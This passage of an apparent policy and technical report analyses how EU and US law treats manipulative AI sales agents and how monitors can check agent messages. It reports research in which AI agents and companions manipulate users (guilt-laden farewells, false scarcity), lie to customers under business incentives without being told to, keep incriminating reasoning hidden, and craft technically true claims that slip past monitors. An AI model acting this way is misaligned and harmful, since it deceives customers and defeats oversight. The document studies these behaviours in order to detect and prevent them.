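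This condition excludes some systems that clearly use banned techniques. For instance, a therapeutic chatbot might use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The European Commission accepts that users may experience some discomfort and stress, but considers this unavoidable and outweighed by the benefit to their health.

Harm is the condition that depends most on what happens after the message. The monitor would need data on whether the customer paid, for how long, and how the loss affected someone in his position. It can at least calculate the maximum financial loss from the contract by multiplying the price by the longest period the customer could keep paying. Psychological harm has no such maximum, and a monitor with access to only one conversation may find no sign of it.

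The European Commission also asks whether the provider or the company using the system could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. A monitor can be one of those measures. But its logs could also count against a company that ignored months of warnings, because the company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Unlike the FTC's deception test, the ban extends beyond commerce, so it can apply to an agent that writes to voters. Harm would probably be the hardest condition to meet in that case, because a voter who changes her vote because of a misleading message may suffer no injury or financial loss. The European Commission mentions broader societal harm, but mainly as something that can compound other kinds of harm.

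### The hotel message under the ban

The booking site's two sentences raise different questions under each condition.

| Condition | "Only two rooms left at this price." | "Most guests add our free cancellation cover." |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Manipulative if it exploits fear of missing out; deceptive if it suggests a nearly full hotel | Deceptive if "free" suggests that guests will never pay |
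| Objective | An instruction to create urgency would show it | An instruction to avoid mentioning the charge would show it |
| Impaired decision | Depends on whether the guest knows about the other 38 rooms | Depends on whether the guest learns of the charge before accepting |
| Different decision | Would the guest have waited or compared hotels? | Would the guest have refused the cover or cancelled in time? |
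| Significant harm | Very unlikely, since an identical room costs 1 euro more | Probably not |

The sentence about the cover may meet every other condition, but the charge is small. A guest who notices it after three payments has lost 27 euros, and one who pays for a full year has lost 108. A guest who can cancel can stop the loss as soon as he sees the charge on his bank statement.

If 100,000 guests each paid for three months they didn't want, the booking site would collect 2.7 million euros in total. The European Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also says the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, many small losses do not add up to a significant harm.

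Nine euros a month might matter to a guest already deep in debt, especially if it triggers overdraft fees or adds to other forgotten subscriptions. The guidelines set no minimum sum, so a regulator could treat such a case differently.

Using AI to trick people into spending a few euros would usually fall short of the harm threshold in Article 5(1)(a), but it may still be illegal under EU consumer law, which has no such threshold. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* therefore described the ban too broadly when it reported, as the guidelines came out, that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money.

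Since the ban applies only when every condition is met, the monitor could first check the most money the person could lose and set aside most small purchases without estimating what anyone believed. It should not do this when a conversation touches on health, self-harm or emotional dependency, because the contract price is a poor measure of the possible harm.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. It has the same requirements as Article 5(1)(a) for significant harm and for the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It also does not require an appreciable impairment of informed decision-making. The European Commission explains that these people's vulnerabilities already reduce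 their ability to make informed decisions. An honest message could therefore fall under this ban if it exploits the recipient's vulnerability.

The examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, and a system that sells older people unnecessary insurance by exploiting their reduced cognitive capacity. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could fall under Article 5(1)(a). The ban also leaves out general consumer data of the kind a booking site has, such as someone's phone model or how much and where they travel. It can cover the use of postcodes, and the European Commission gives the example of using them to advertise predatory financial products to people in low-income areas who are in serious financial difficulty.

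A monitor would first have to establish that the agent knew or inferred the vulnerability, and then that the agent used it. Suppose a guest reveals that she is 79, and the agent starts pressing her to take the cancellation cover. The monitor could run the agent again on the same conversation with her age removed, a kind of test that is much easier to do with a program than with a person. If the pressure disappears, her age was probably the reason for it.

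The harm threshold still applies, although the European Commission accepts that a harm minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable group. Nine euros a month would probably still be too little to meet the threshold, even for this guest, but a series of unnecessary policies that used up her savings would meet it.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both bans in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's list of the changes, shows two additions to Article 5 and no change to the provisions on manipulation and vulnerabilities. The additions cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that they took effect on 2 December.

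The new bans deal more clearly with unintended behaviour. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider can be liable for a system not intended to generate such material if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards, such as filters and output controls, are missing. A similar standard would help with manipulation, because a monitor can measure whether an agent reproduces a technique across repeated runs of the same conversation. However, the legislators did not extend the standard to Article 5(1)(a), and the Court of Justice is not obliged to adopt it.

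The original bans have applied since February 2025. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcing them and can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). That enforcement faced its first test in October, over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No regulator appears to have published a decision on manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) by early December, so companies have the European Commission's examples to work from but no decided case about a sales agent.

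## Dark-pattern rules: general prohibitions and lists of banned tricks

The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, so it rarely covers a trick that costs someone a few euros. Dark-pattern rules have no such threshold, and they take two forms. A general clause prohibits any design that has a certain effect on people, such as deceiving them, and leaves authorities and courts to decide which designs do. A blacklist names practices that are banned in all circumstances. A monitor can apply many blacklist entries by checking what the company did, but to apply a general clause it has to estimate how customers will react.

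In *Explaining dark pattern*, Rijo (2026) attributes the manipulation to the screen's structure rather than to false statements on it, so a page can steer people even if every price is accurate. A chat has little visual structure, but the agent still decides what to mention first, how often to repeat an offer and what to reply when a customer says no.

### General clauses

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A site that lists rooms for many hotels is probably a platform, while a single hotel's own website is not. Article 25 excludes practices that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or General Data Protection Regulation already covers. Selling rooms to consumers falls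 under the Directive, so Article 25 probably doesn't apply to the hotel message. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent the risks of harmful design.

The 2005 Directive covers almost anything a business does to promote or sell a product to consumers, including what its agent writes in a chat. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, roughly the care people can expect of an honest trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. More specific clauses deal with misleading practices, which can include presenting accurate information deceptively, and aggressive practices, which rely on harassment, coercion or undue influence.

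A misleading or aggressive practice must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that this term includes even the decision to enter a shop. The father who stops comparing hotels because he thinks this one is nearly full may therefore have taken such a decision before he pays anything.

Under a general clause in California's privacy law, agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The clause would matter if the booking agent coaxed a guest into sharing her phone contacts. It has little bearing on the hotel message, which is meant to get her to spend money.

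### The average consumer

The Directive uses the average-consumer benchmark that the European Commission borrowed for the AI Act. According to the Directive's preamble, courts and authorities have to determine the average consumer's typical reaction using their own judgement, not a statistical test.

This differs from the FTC's approach, under which misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. Suppose a copy test found that one guest in five took the hotel message to mean that the hotel was nearly full. The FTC might well regard that as a significant minority. A European court could accept that figure but still conclude that the average guest would notice the words "at this price". It could also find the message misleading without any survey. The measured share of misled guests is useful evidence in Europe, but no particular percentage decides the case, so an operator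 that sets its monitor's alarm at 20% is making a policy choice.

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer is. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority treated this as an aggressive practice and fined the bank 4.7 million euros. The Italian court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is the perfectly rational agent of classical economics. It also asked about framing, which here means presenting an optional purchase as if it were compulsory.

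The Court kept the usual definition but said it allows that cognitive biases may impair a person's decisions. An authority that relies on such a bias must still establish that, in the circumstances of the case, the practice is likely to affect a reasonably well-informed and careful person enough to materially distort their behaviour. Offering a loan and unrelated insurance at the same time is not always aggressive or unfair.

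The booking agent also sells a protection product alongside something else, and "most guests add" appeals to people's tendency to follow the crowd. After *Compass Banca*, the booking site can't argue that careful guests are immune to that tendency. But not every mention of other guests is a breach, so a monitor needs an audience model to estimate how strongly this mention affects this kind of guest.

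### Blacklists

Annex I of the Directive originally listed 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and later amendments added more. If a practice matches an entry, nobody has to show that it changed the average consumer's decision. Several entries could apply to a sales agent.

One entry bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to elicit an immediate decision. Another bans giving materially inaccurate information about market conditions or the possibility of finding the product, in order to get the consumer to buy on worse terms than the market normally offers. The hotel's room count is accurate and mentions no deadline, so neither entry fits it well. Both entries also specify a purpose, so a false statement alone may not be enough. The operator's instructions could be evidence of that purpose.

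The word "free" is easier to challenge. Annex I bans describing a product as free if the consumer has to pay anything beyond the unavoidable cost of responding to the offer and collecting the item or having it delivered. The booking site could reply that the first fortnight's cover is free and that it charges only for the cover after that. That defence would be easier to make if the agent had written "free for 14 days". A monitor can find the problem by comparing the message with the contract.

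India's consumer authority issued a list of 13 dark patterns in 2023. The list includes false urgency, which covers "falsely stating or implying" urgency or scarcity to mislead someone into buying at once. One example, of false data on high demand "without appropriate context", is a message that only two rooms are left and 30 other people are looking at them. The list also includes confirm shaming, which means using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to push someone into a purchase. The example is a flight-booking site that makes customers who decline insurance choose the phrase "I will stay unsecured".

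The word "implying" makes India's ban wider than a ban on false statements. It also makes the list much less convenient to use, because a monitor must still estimate how guests read "only two rooms left at this price" to determine what it implies. India's authority also describes its definitions and illustrations as guidance whose application may vary with the facts, so they are less absolute than the entries in Annex I.

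### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state instead of through 27 sets of national rules. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would keep the substance of the Directive, including its general clause and Annex I, and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and other digital practices.

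Article 10 combines both legal forms. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article's first paragraph forbids traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "likely to otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a single hotel. As under the FTC's test, a likely effect is enough. A chat window on the booking site surely counts as an interface, but it is less clear whether a text message from the same agent does. The rules carried over from the Directive would cover both.

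The second paragraph of Article 10 refers to a new Part III of Annex I, a blacklist of deceptive designs. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the list has ten entries, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that when the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the proposal, her example of a dark pattern was an online shop falsely claiming that only five items were left. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) also describes a ban on false claims that a product is almost sold out.

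Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), says existing law often prohibits these designs already, but requires complex assessments of unfairness that have not stopped them from spreading. A 2022 Commission study, which the consumer organisation BEUC cites in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. This only partly supports the argument for clearer rules, because some dark patterns are lawful, and false time limits had been on the blacklist since 2005. Listing a trick evidently does not get rid of it without enforcement. The Commission seems to agree, since it wants the power to investigate some cross-border infringements itself and to impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

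The third paragraph of Article 10 would let the Commission extend or change the new list by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process. Only the EU's legislators can change Annex I today. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the idea but want the power to cover the entire blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects an argument about whether a new outright ban is too essential a matter to delegate. Companies would need to put a date and version number on a monitor's list, because a message that passes in March might match a new entry by June.

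Two other provisions of the proposal would affect the booking site. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it at the end, after a reminder. That would probably end cover that starts charging on day 15 because the guest did nothing. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digitalregeln* that the rule does not apply to trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro. The booking site could charge one euro for the first fortnight and carry on much as before, though it would have to drop the word "free".

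The other provision concerns vulnerable consumers. The Directive protects groups that are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal would add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not only because they belong to a fixed category. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose said in a parliamentary committee that most people can be deceived online. BEUC, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), wants the definition of the average consumer itself to reflect this.

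The proposed wording would probably not help the father, because few courts would call being tired late at night a grave circumstance. A bereaved guest booking a room for a funeral has a better claim, and if she has told the agent why she is travelling, the monitor can read it in the conversation.

It is unclear how the new rules would fit with the DSA. Busch and colleagues note that existing laws would take precedence over the proposal where they overlap. But the Directive takes precedence over the DSA, and the proposal would replace references to the Directive with references to the new regulation, so each law could end up giving precedence to the other. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks for clarification. The proposal's rules on AI agents concern agents that shop on a consumer's behalf, so they don't resolve this for sellers.

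All of this is still a proposal. As of mid-November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position. The draft would apply 12 months after entering into force, and Busch and colleagues mention a timetable that would bind companies fully by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the Directive and its older blacklist remain the law.

### From screens to messages

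Legislators wrote most of these entries with buttons, boxes and pop-ups in mind. Many of the tricks work just as well in conversation, but the evidence a monitor needs is often elsewhere.

| Practice | On a screen | In a chat with the booking agent | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False scarcity | A "2 left" label on a well-stocked product | "Only two rooms left" when 40 are on sale at the same price | Stock records at the time of sending |
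| Shaming a refusal | A button marked "I will stay unsecured" | "So you'd rather gamble with your children's holiday?" | The wording of the reply to a refusal |
| Nagging | A pop-up that returns each time someone closes it | A fourth offer of the cover after three refusals | The number of offers since the first refusal |
| Hindering exit | A cancellation link hidden in a menu | A request to cancel meets another question or a new offer | Whether the agent carried out the request, and how soon |
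| Pre-ticked add-on | A ticked box for insurance | The agent puts the cover in the basket without asking | The tool logs |

To detect nagging and hindering exit, the monitor needs the whole conversation, because a polite offer of cover looks the same whether it is the first or the fourth. Someone also has to set the monitor a limit on repeated offers, since repeating an offer once, after the guest has changed her dates, may be helpful rather than nagging.

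The most direct evidence on hindering exit comes from companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o play a user who chats with an app and then says goodbye. They collected 200 farewells from each of six apps and checked the replies for tactics that discouraged the user from leaving. These included guilt ("I exist solely for you"), hints at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and role-played physical restraint. Such tactics appeared in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on the wellness app Flourish.

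De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in four preregistered experiments with about 3,300 US adults. Participants chatted with a companion, said goodbye, and received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though this may amount to only a handful of messages, because people normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. In the final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

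A fact-checker would flag few of these farewells, because a plea to stay makes no claim about a product. A monitor could catch many of them without an audience model by looking for a goodbye from the user followed by a reply that doesn't accept it. It is less clear whether the law forbids them, since the user buys nothing by staying. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would help by stating that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. It would also require companies to provide an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies might use the switch as a defence for manipulation that is unlawful anyway.

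Ordinary chatbots also show some of these patterns. Kran, Nguyen, Kundu and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, and ran it on 14 models from five companies. LLM judges found a dark pattern in 48% of responses on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

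These percentages are not estimates of how often chatbots break the law, because the prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, the models are now old, and the categories match the legal lists poorly. User retention, in which a chatbot cultivates a sense of friendship to keep someone talking, is related to hindering exit. But the benchmark also includes sycophancy and generating harmful content, which are on none of the blacklists, and it omits false scarcity, shaming and nagging. A company that wants to know whether its sales agent uses blacklisted tricks would have to write a test based on the lists.

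### How the hotel message gets past the list

A blacklist lets a monitor check a message against records instead of judging how it would affect the reader. If the AI agent writes that two rooms are left at 120 euros and the database shows nine, the monitor can block the message in milliseconds and give a reason that anyone can verify, whether or not the travel agent would have seen through the claim.

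The hotel message passes the same check, because two rooms really are left at that price. A seller can also make such a sentence true on purpose. A booking site that splits 40 identical rooms into price bands a euro apart can have "only two left" at some price for most of the season. An agent rewarded per sale could learn to do the same. If the monitor blocks only false scarcity claims, training will favour accurate sentences that create the same worry. Article 29 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, and it might cover price bands that exist only to make scarcity claims true. But a regulator would have to prove that purpose, and hotels have ordinary reasons to vary their prices.

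EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* calls for something between the two legal forms, a list of borderline tactics that the law would presume unfair unless the company proves otherwise. Article 10 has no such category, but an operator could build one into its monitor. The monitor would hold any message that mentions a small number of rooms left until the agent also stated how many similar rooms were available at other prices. This would delay some harmless messages, such as those to the travel agent, but would remove the need to guess what each guest understood.

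Without a grey list, the sentence about the rooms has to be judged under the general clause. The monitor must assess whether the presentation, though accurate, is likely to deceive the average guest, and whether that guest would then be likely to book sooner, or stop looking, when he otherwise would not have. In 2019, after pressure from European consumer authorities, Booking.com undertook to make clear that similar statements, such as "last room available!", referred only to its own platform. The commitment was not a court ruling, but it shows that authorities were concerned with what travellers would infer from a room count as well as the count itself.

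The remedy in that case was to add the missing context, and a monitor that can rewrite messages could do the same by writing "Two rooms left at 120 euros, and 38 more like them at 121." If this version sold fewer rooms, the drop in sales would be some of the best available evidence that the original wording was changing guests' decisions.

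## Checking a message against records and against the agent's goal

Parts of all three legal tests require no knowledge of the audience. A monitor can check whether a message is accurate by comparing the agent's claims with the company's records. It can also search the agent's instructions, reward and reasoning for an aim to mislead. This search can show the message's purpose, which sometimes makes it unnecessary to estimate how customers will react.

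### Splitting a message into claims

A record check begins by turning the message into statements that are each true or false on their own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model to do this. The model first discards anything nobody could verify, such as "you'll love it here". It then resolves ambiguous wording where the context allows, and splits each sentence into claims that make sense by themselves, with inferred context in brackets. The first sentence of the hotel message might become "[The hotel] has only two rooms left at [120 euros]".

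Claimify's treatment of ambiguity suits a fact-checker better than a monitor. Its model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on what a sentence means. If not, Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. A monitor that did the same would let the vaguest sales talk through, so it should flag those sentences instead. Judging whether readers would agree also requires a simple model of the audience, which this step might not seem to need.

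Extraction is otherwise accurate. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source, and 13 others made no sense without the surrounding text. These were factual answers to questions, though, and sales messages rely more on hints.

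Splitting also makes the later verdicts more accurate. In *CREDENCE* (2026), it raised fact-checking accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple and by 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. The hotel message's second sentence claims both that most guests add the cover and that the cover is free. A checker that gave the sentence a single verdict might confirm the first claim and overlook the second.

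### Matching claims to records

The monitor then looks for a record that confirms or contradicts each claim, and labels the claim true, false or unsupported. It can check the number of rooms against stock data and the price of the cover against the contract, but a claim that a mattress relieves back pain needs test results. Without the "unsupported" label, the monitor would have to guess whenever it found no relevant record.

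A program can check a room count with a simple lookup, but "most guests add our cover" summarises thousands of bookings, so the program has to write and run a database query to check it. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) does this and returns its queries with its verdict, so anyone who can read the queries can check the work. It labelled 94.3% of claims correctly on TabFact, a standard test that uses small tables.

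Claims are harder to check against larger databases. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on generated claims about 80 real databases, excluding simple lookups. Each claim had an average of 4.6 million records behind it. The best model, GPT-5-mini, gave the right verdict for 82.7% of claims, and 17 models scored below 55%. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the false claims but only 75% of the true ones, so a monitor built on it would stop most false statements but also block many honest messages. All 30 were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025. A current frontier model would probably do better, at a higher cost per message.

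The models also misused the third verdict, "not enough information". GPT-5-mini gave a definite answer for 22% of the claims that the database could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 32%. Some open models made the opposite error. Qwen3, for example, answered "not enough information" for about half of the claims that the database did settle.

A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5.2 agent to check what human operators had told customers about a bank's referral programme. The agent found full support in the available records for 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims. About half of the rest involved missing or incomplete customer records. Manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected.

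On a sample of 100 examples, the checker found 90% of the claims that lacked full support, but a third of its flags were mistaken. Stoianov and colleagues had tuned it to accept false alarms, which makes sense for reviewing old conversations. In a live sales chat, the same settings would delay many honest replies.

Small differences in published accuracy may not show which fact-checking model is better. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of the models they tested.

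### Having the evidence first

In the US, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, under a policy statement on substantiation that the FTC appended to a 1984 decision. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the company has some support for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. A company that lacks a reasonable basis when it makes the claim breaks the law even if the claim later proves true. Later evidence may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, or to impose a narrower order, but the company is still liable.

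The FTC expects a company to "possess and rely upon" its evidence, so it matters whether a claim is checked before or after an AI agent sends it. Suppose the booking agent writes "only two rooms left" without querying the stock database, because such sentences have sold well, and two rooms happen to remain. A monitor that checks the database afterwards will find the claim true, but the tool logs will show that the agent guessed. The booking site had the stock data all along, but it is hard to argue that the site relied on figures nobody had looked up. A monitor can largely avoid this problem by checking the database before the message goes out and storing the result with a timestamp.

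How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests it refers to. For a claim to treat a serious disease, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* calls for at least one randomised, well-controlled human clinical trial, normally double-blind. A monitor could store a list of claim types and the documents each one needs, although confirming that a trial report exists is much easier than judging whether the trial was sound.

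The requirement also covers implied claims, because the FTC expects companies to know the reasonable interpretations of their advertising. If reasonable guests would conclude that the hotel is nearly full, the booking site needs evidence that it is, and its own records show the opposite. The monitor can check those records instantly, but it must first estimate what guests would conclude.

### Looking for an aim to mislead

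Proof that the sender aimed to mislead makes a violation easier to establish under both the FTC's test and the AI Act's. The FTC can presume parts of its test from intent, and the AI Act requires either an objective or an effect. Evidence about the sender therefore replaces part of the prediction about how the audience will respond.

An LLM judge can search the operator's instructions for such an aim, but agents also deceive customers without being told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service agents serve customers who are owed something, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. If it answers correctly and then tells the customer otherwise, the false statement is probably not due to ignorance.

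Across 18 models, agents told to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation made false claims in about 69% of conversations. Agents that had only a business reason to deny it, with no instruction to lie, made false claims in 24 to 25%. GPT-5.5 made none in either condition, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of conversations when it had only the business reason. A monitor that searched only the instructions for deception would miss these uninstructed cases, and finding a reward per sale would not prove that the agent aimed to deceive.

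The agent's stated reasoning can be more revealing, as it was for the 69 emails that had passed Li and colleagues' earlier checks. However, the model generates this reasoning as text, and it may not mention everything that influenced the message. For example, if training favoured sentences about scarcity because customers bought out of fear of missing out, the agent's reasoning may contain only "mention availability, then offer the cover", with no mention of that fear. An agent could also learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if training penalised them. Innocent reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that an agent isn't trying to mislead, although a stated plan to mislead is strong evidence that it is.

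*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates two reasons why a model might produce a false statement. Either its training made the wording likely, or the model favours the statement because it is expected to mislead. A monitor could test for the second reason by experiment, even when the statement is true. For example, it could rerun the hotel conversation, changing only that the guest mentions having seen the 38 rooms at 121 euros. The sentence about the last two rooms could still save her a euro, so if the agent now leaves it out, the agent was probably using it for its effect on guests who didn't know about the other rooms.

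Asking the model what it believes is less reliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily alters a language model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model might therefore answer KnownLieBench's neutral question as an impartial expert and then write to the customer as a company representative.

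### Definitions that include the listener

The checks so far concern the sender and the facts, but formal definitions of deception also involve the person who receives the message. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception for a sender S, a receiver T and a proposition φ. S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
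3. S does not believe φ.

If I_S(d_T) stands for the first condition and B for belief, the definition is

I_S(d_T) ∧ B_T(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B_S(φ).

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through behaviour, so that both terms can apply to software. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have served it at least as well as the one it chose, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

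In the hotel case, φ could be "the hotel is nearly full". If the agent has queried the stock, the tool logs show that it saw 40 rooms, which is good evidence for the third condition. For the second condition, the monitor has to decide whether the father believes φ by estimating what he would do if he saw the full list of rooms. No condition requires the message to be false, so a true sentence can satisfy the definition.

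Researchers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically cause false beliefs which change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This second definition is closer to the FTC's test, which does not require intent. However, a monitor that uses the second definition depends even more on an audience model.

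Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned this effect into a number called belief misalignment. They list k facts, such as whether a house has a garage, and code each as 1 if true and 0 if false. This list is φ. A language model then estimates the listener's beliefs about the same facts, b₀ before the speaker's first message and bₙ after the nth. Belief misalignment is

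R = (1/n) · (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences across the k facts. R is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth.

Suppose that before reading the message, the father gives a probability of 0.3 to the hotel being nearly full (false, so 0) and 0.5 to the cover eventually costing money (true, so 1). Afterwards, he gives them 0.9 and 0.1. His total error rises from 0.8 to 1.8, so R = +1.0 and the message has deceived him. The travel agent might move from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1 and 0.8, which gives R = −0.1, meaning the same message has slightly informed her. The formula is easy to apply once the beliefs are known, but these are invented, and a monitor would have to estimate them.

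Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on simulated conversations about house viewings, nutrition, charitable donations and dividing a set of items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.672 for an LLM judge's count of deceptive messages and 0.609 for its count of falsehoods. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved in any direction reached 0.738, so tracking the listener accounted for much of the improvement. With only 60 conversations, however, chance may explain part of these differences.

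The measure can also be used in training. When the researchers penalised belief misalignment in the house-viewing task, the trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, a reduction their abstract reports as 77.6%. The trained model also did worse at the task, earning a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53.

These scores are values of R that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of listeners deceived. Raw scores in the house task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a listener whose beliefs became neither better nor worse would score about 0.67. None of the eight models scored higher than that without being told to deceive, so their listeners may have ended up no worse informed on average. According to the abstract, models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns by default, but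 this figure matches the average of the LLM judge's counts rather than belief misalignment.

### True statements and omissions

Abdulhai and colleagues present belief misalignment as a way to catch omissions. In one of their examples, a charity worker talks throughout the conversation about a planned community kitchen but never admits that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The LLM judge counted no deceptive messages, while belief misalignment was positive, at 0.25. But the donor already believed before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children. The score rose because the donor's estimated beliefs about two other facts became less accurate. One of these was the kitchen, which the donor had supposedly stopped believing in after hearing so much about it. A measure of change in belief cannot detect an omission that only leaves a false belief in place, and the positive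 score here also depended on a doubtful estimate of the donor's beliefs.

The researchers also excluded inferences that people draw from one fact about another, because human raters would have found this kind of deception hard to evaluate. In their example, a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms. The hotel message "Only two rooms left at this price" can mislead guests about the rest of the hotel in the same way.

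*Truth and Deception* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why checking for literal truth is not enough. A true statement may deceive receivers who expect bias and correct for it, and an untrue one may not. In the model, a higher penalty for literal falsehood reduces the sender's bias but makes messages noisier, so the receiver's beliefs become less precise. A higher penalty for deception makes messages more informative, though more predictably biased. A monitor that blocks only false claims might therefore lead an agent to write less clearly.

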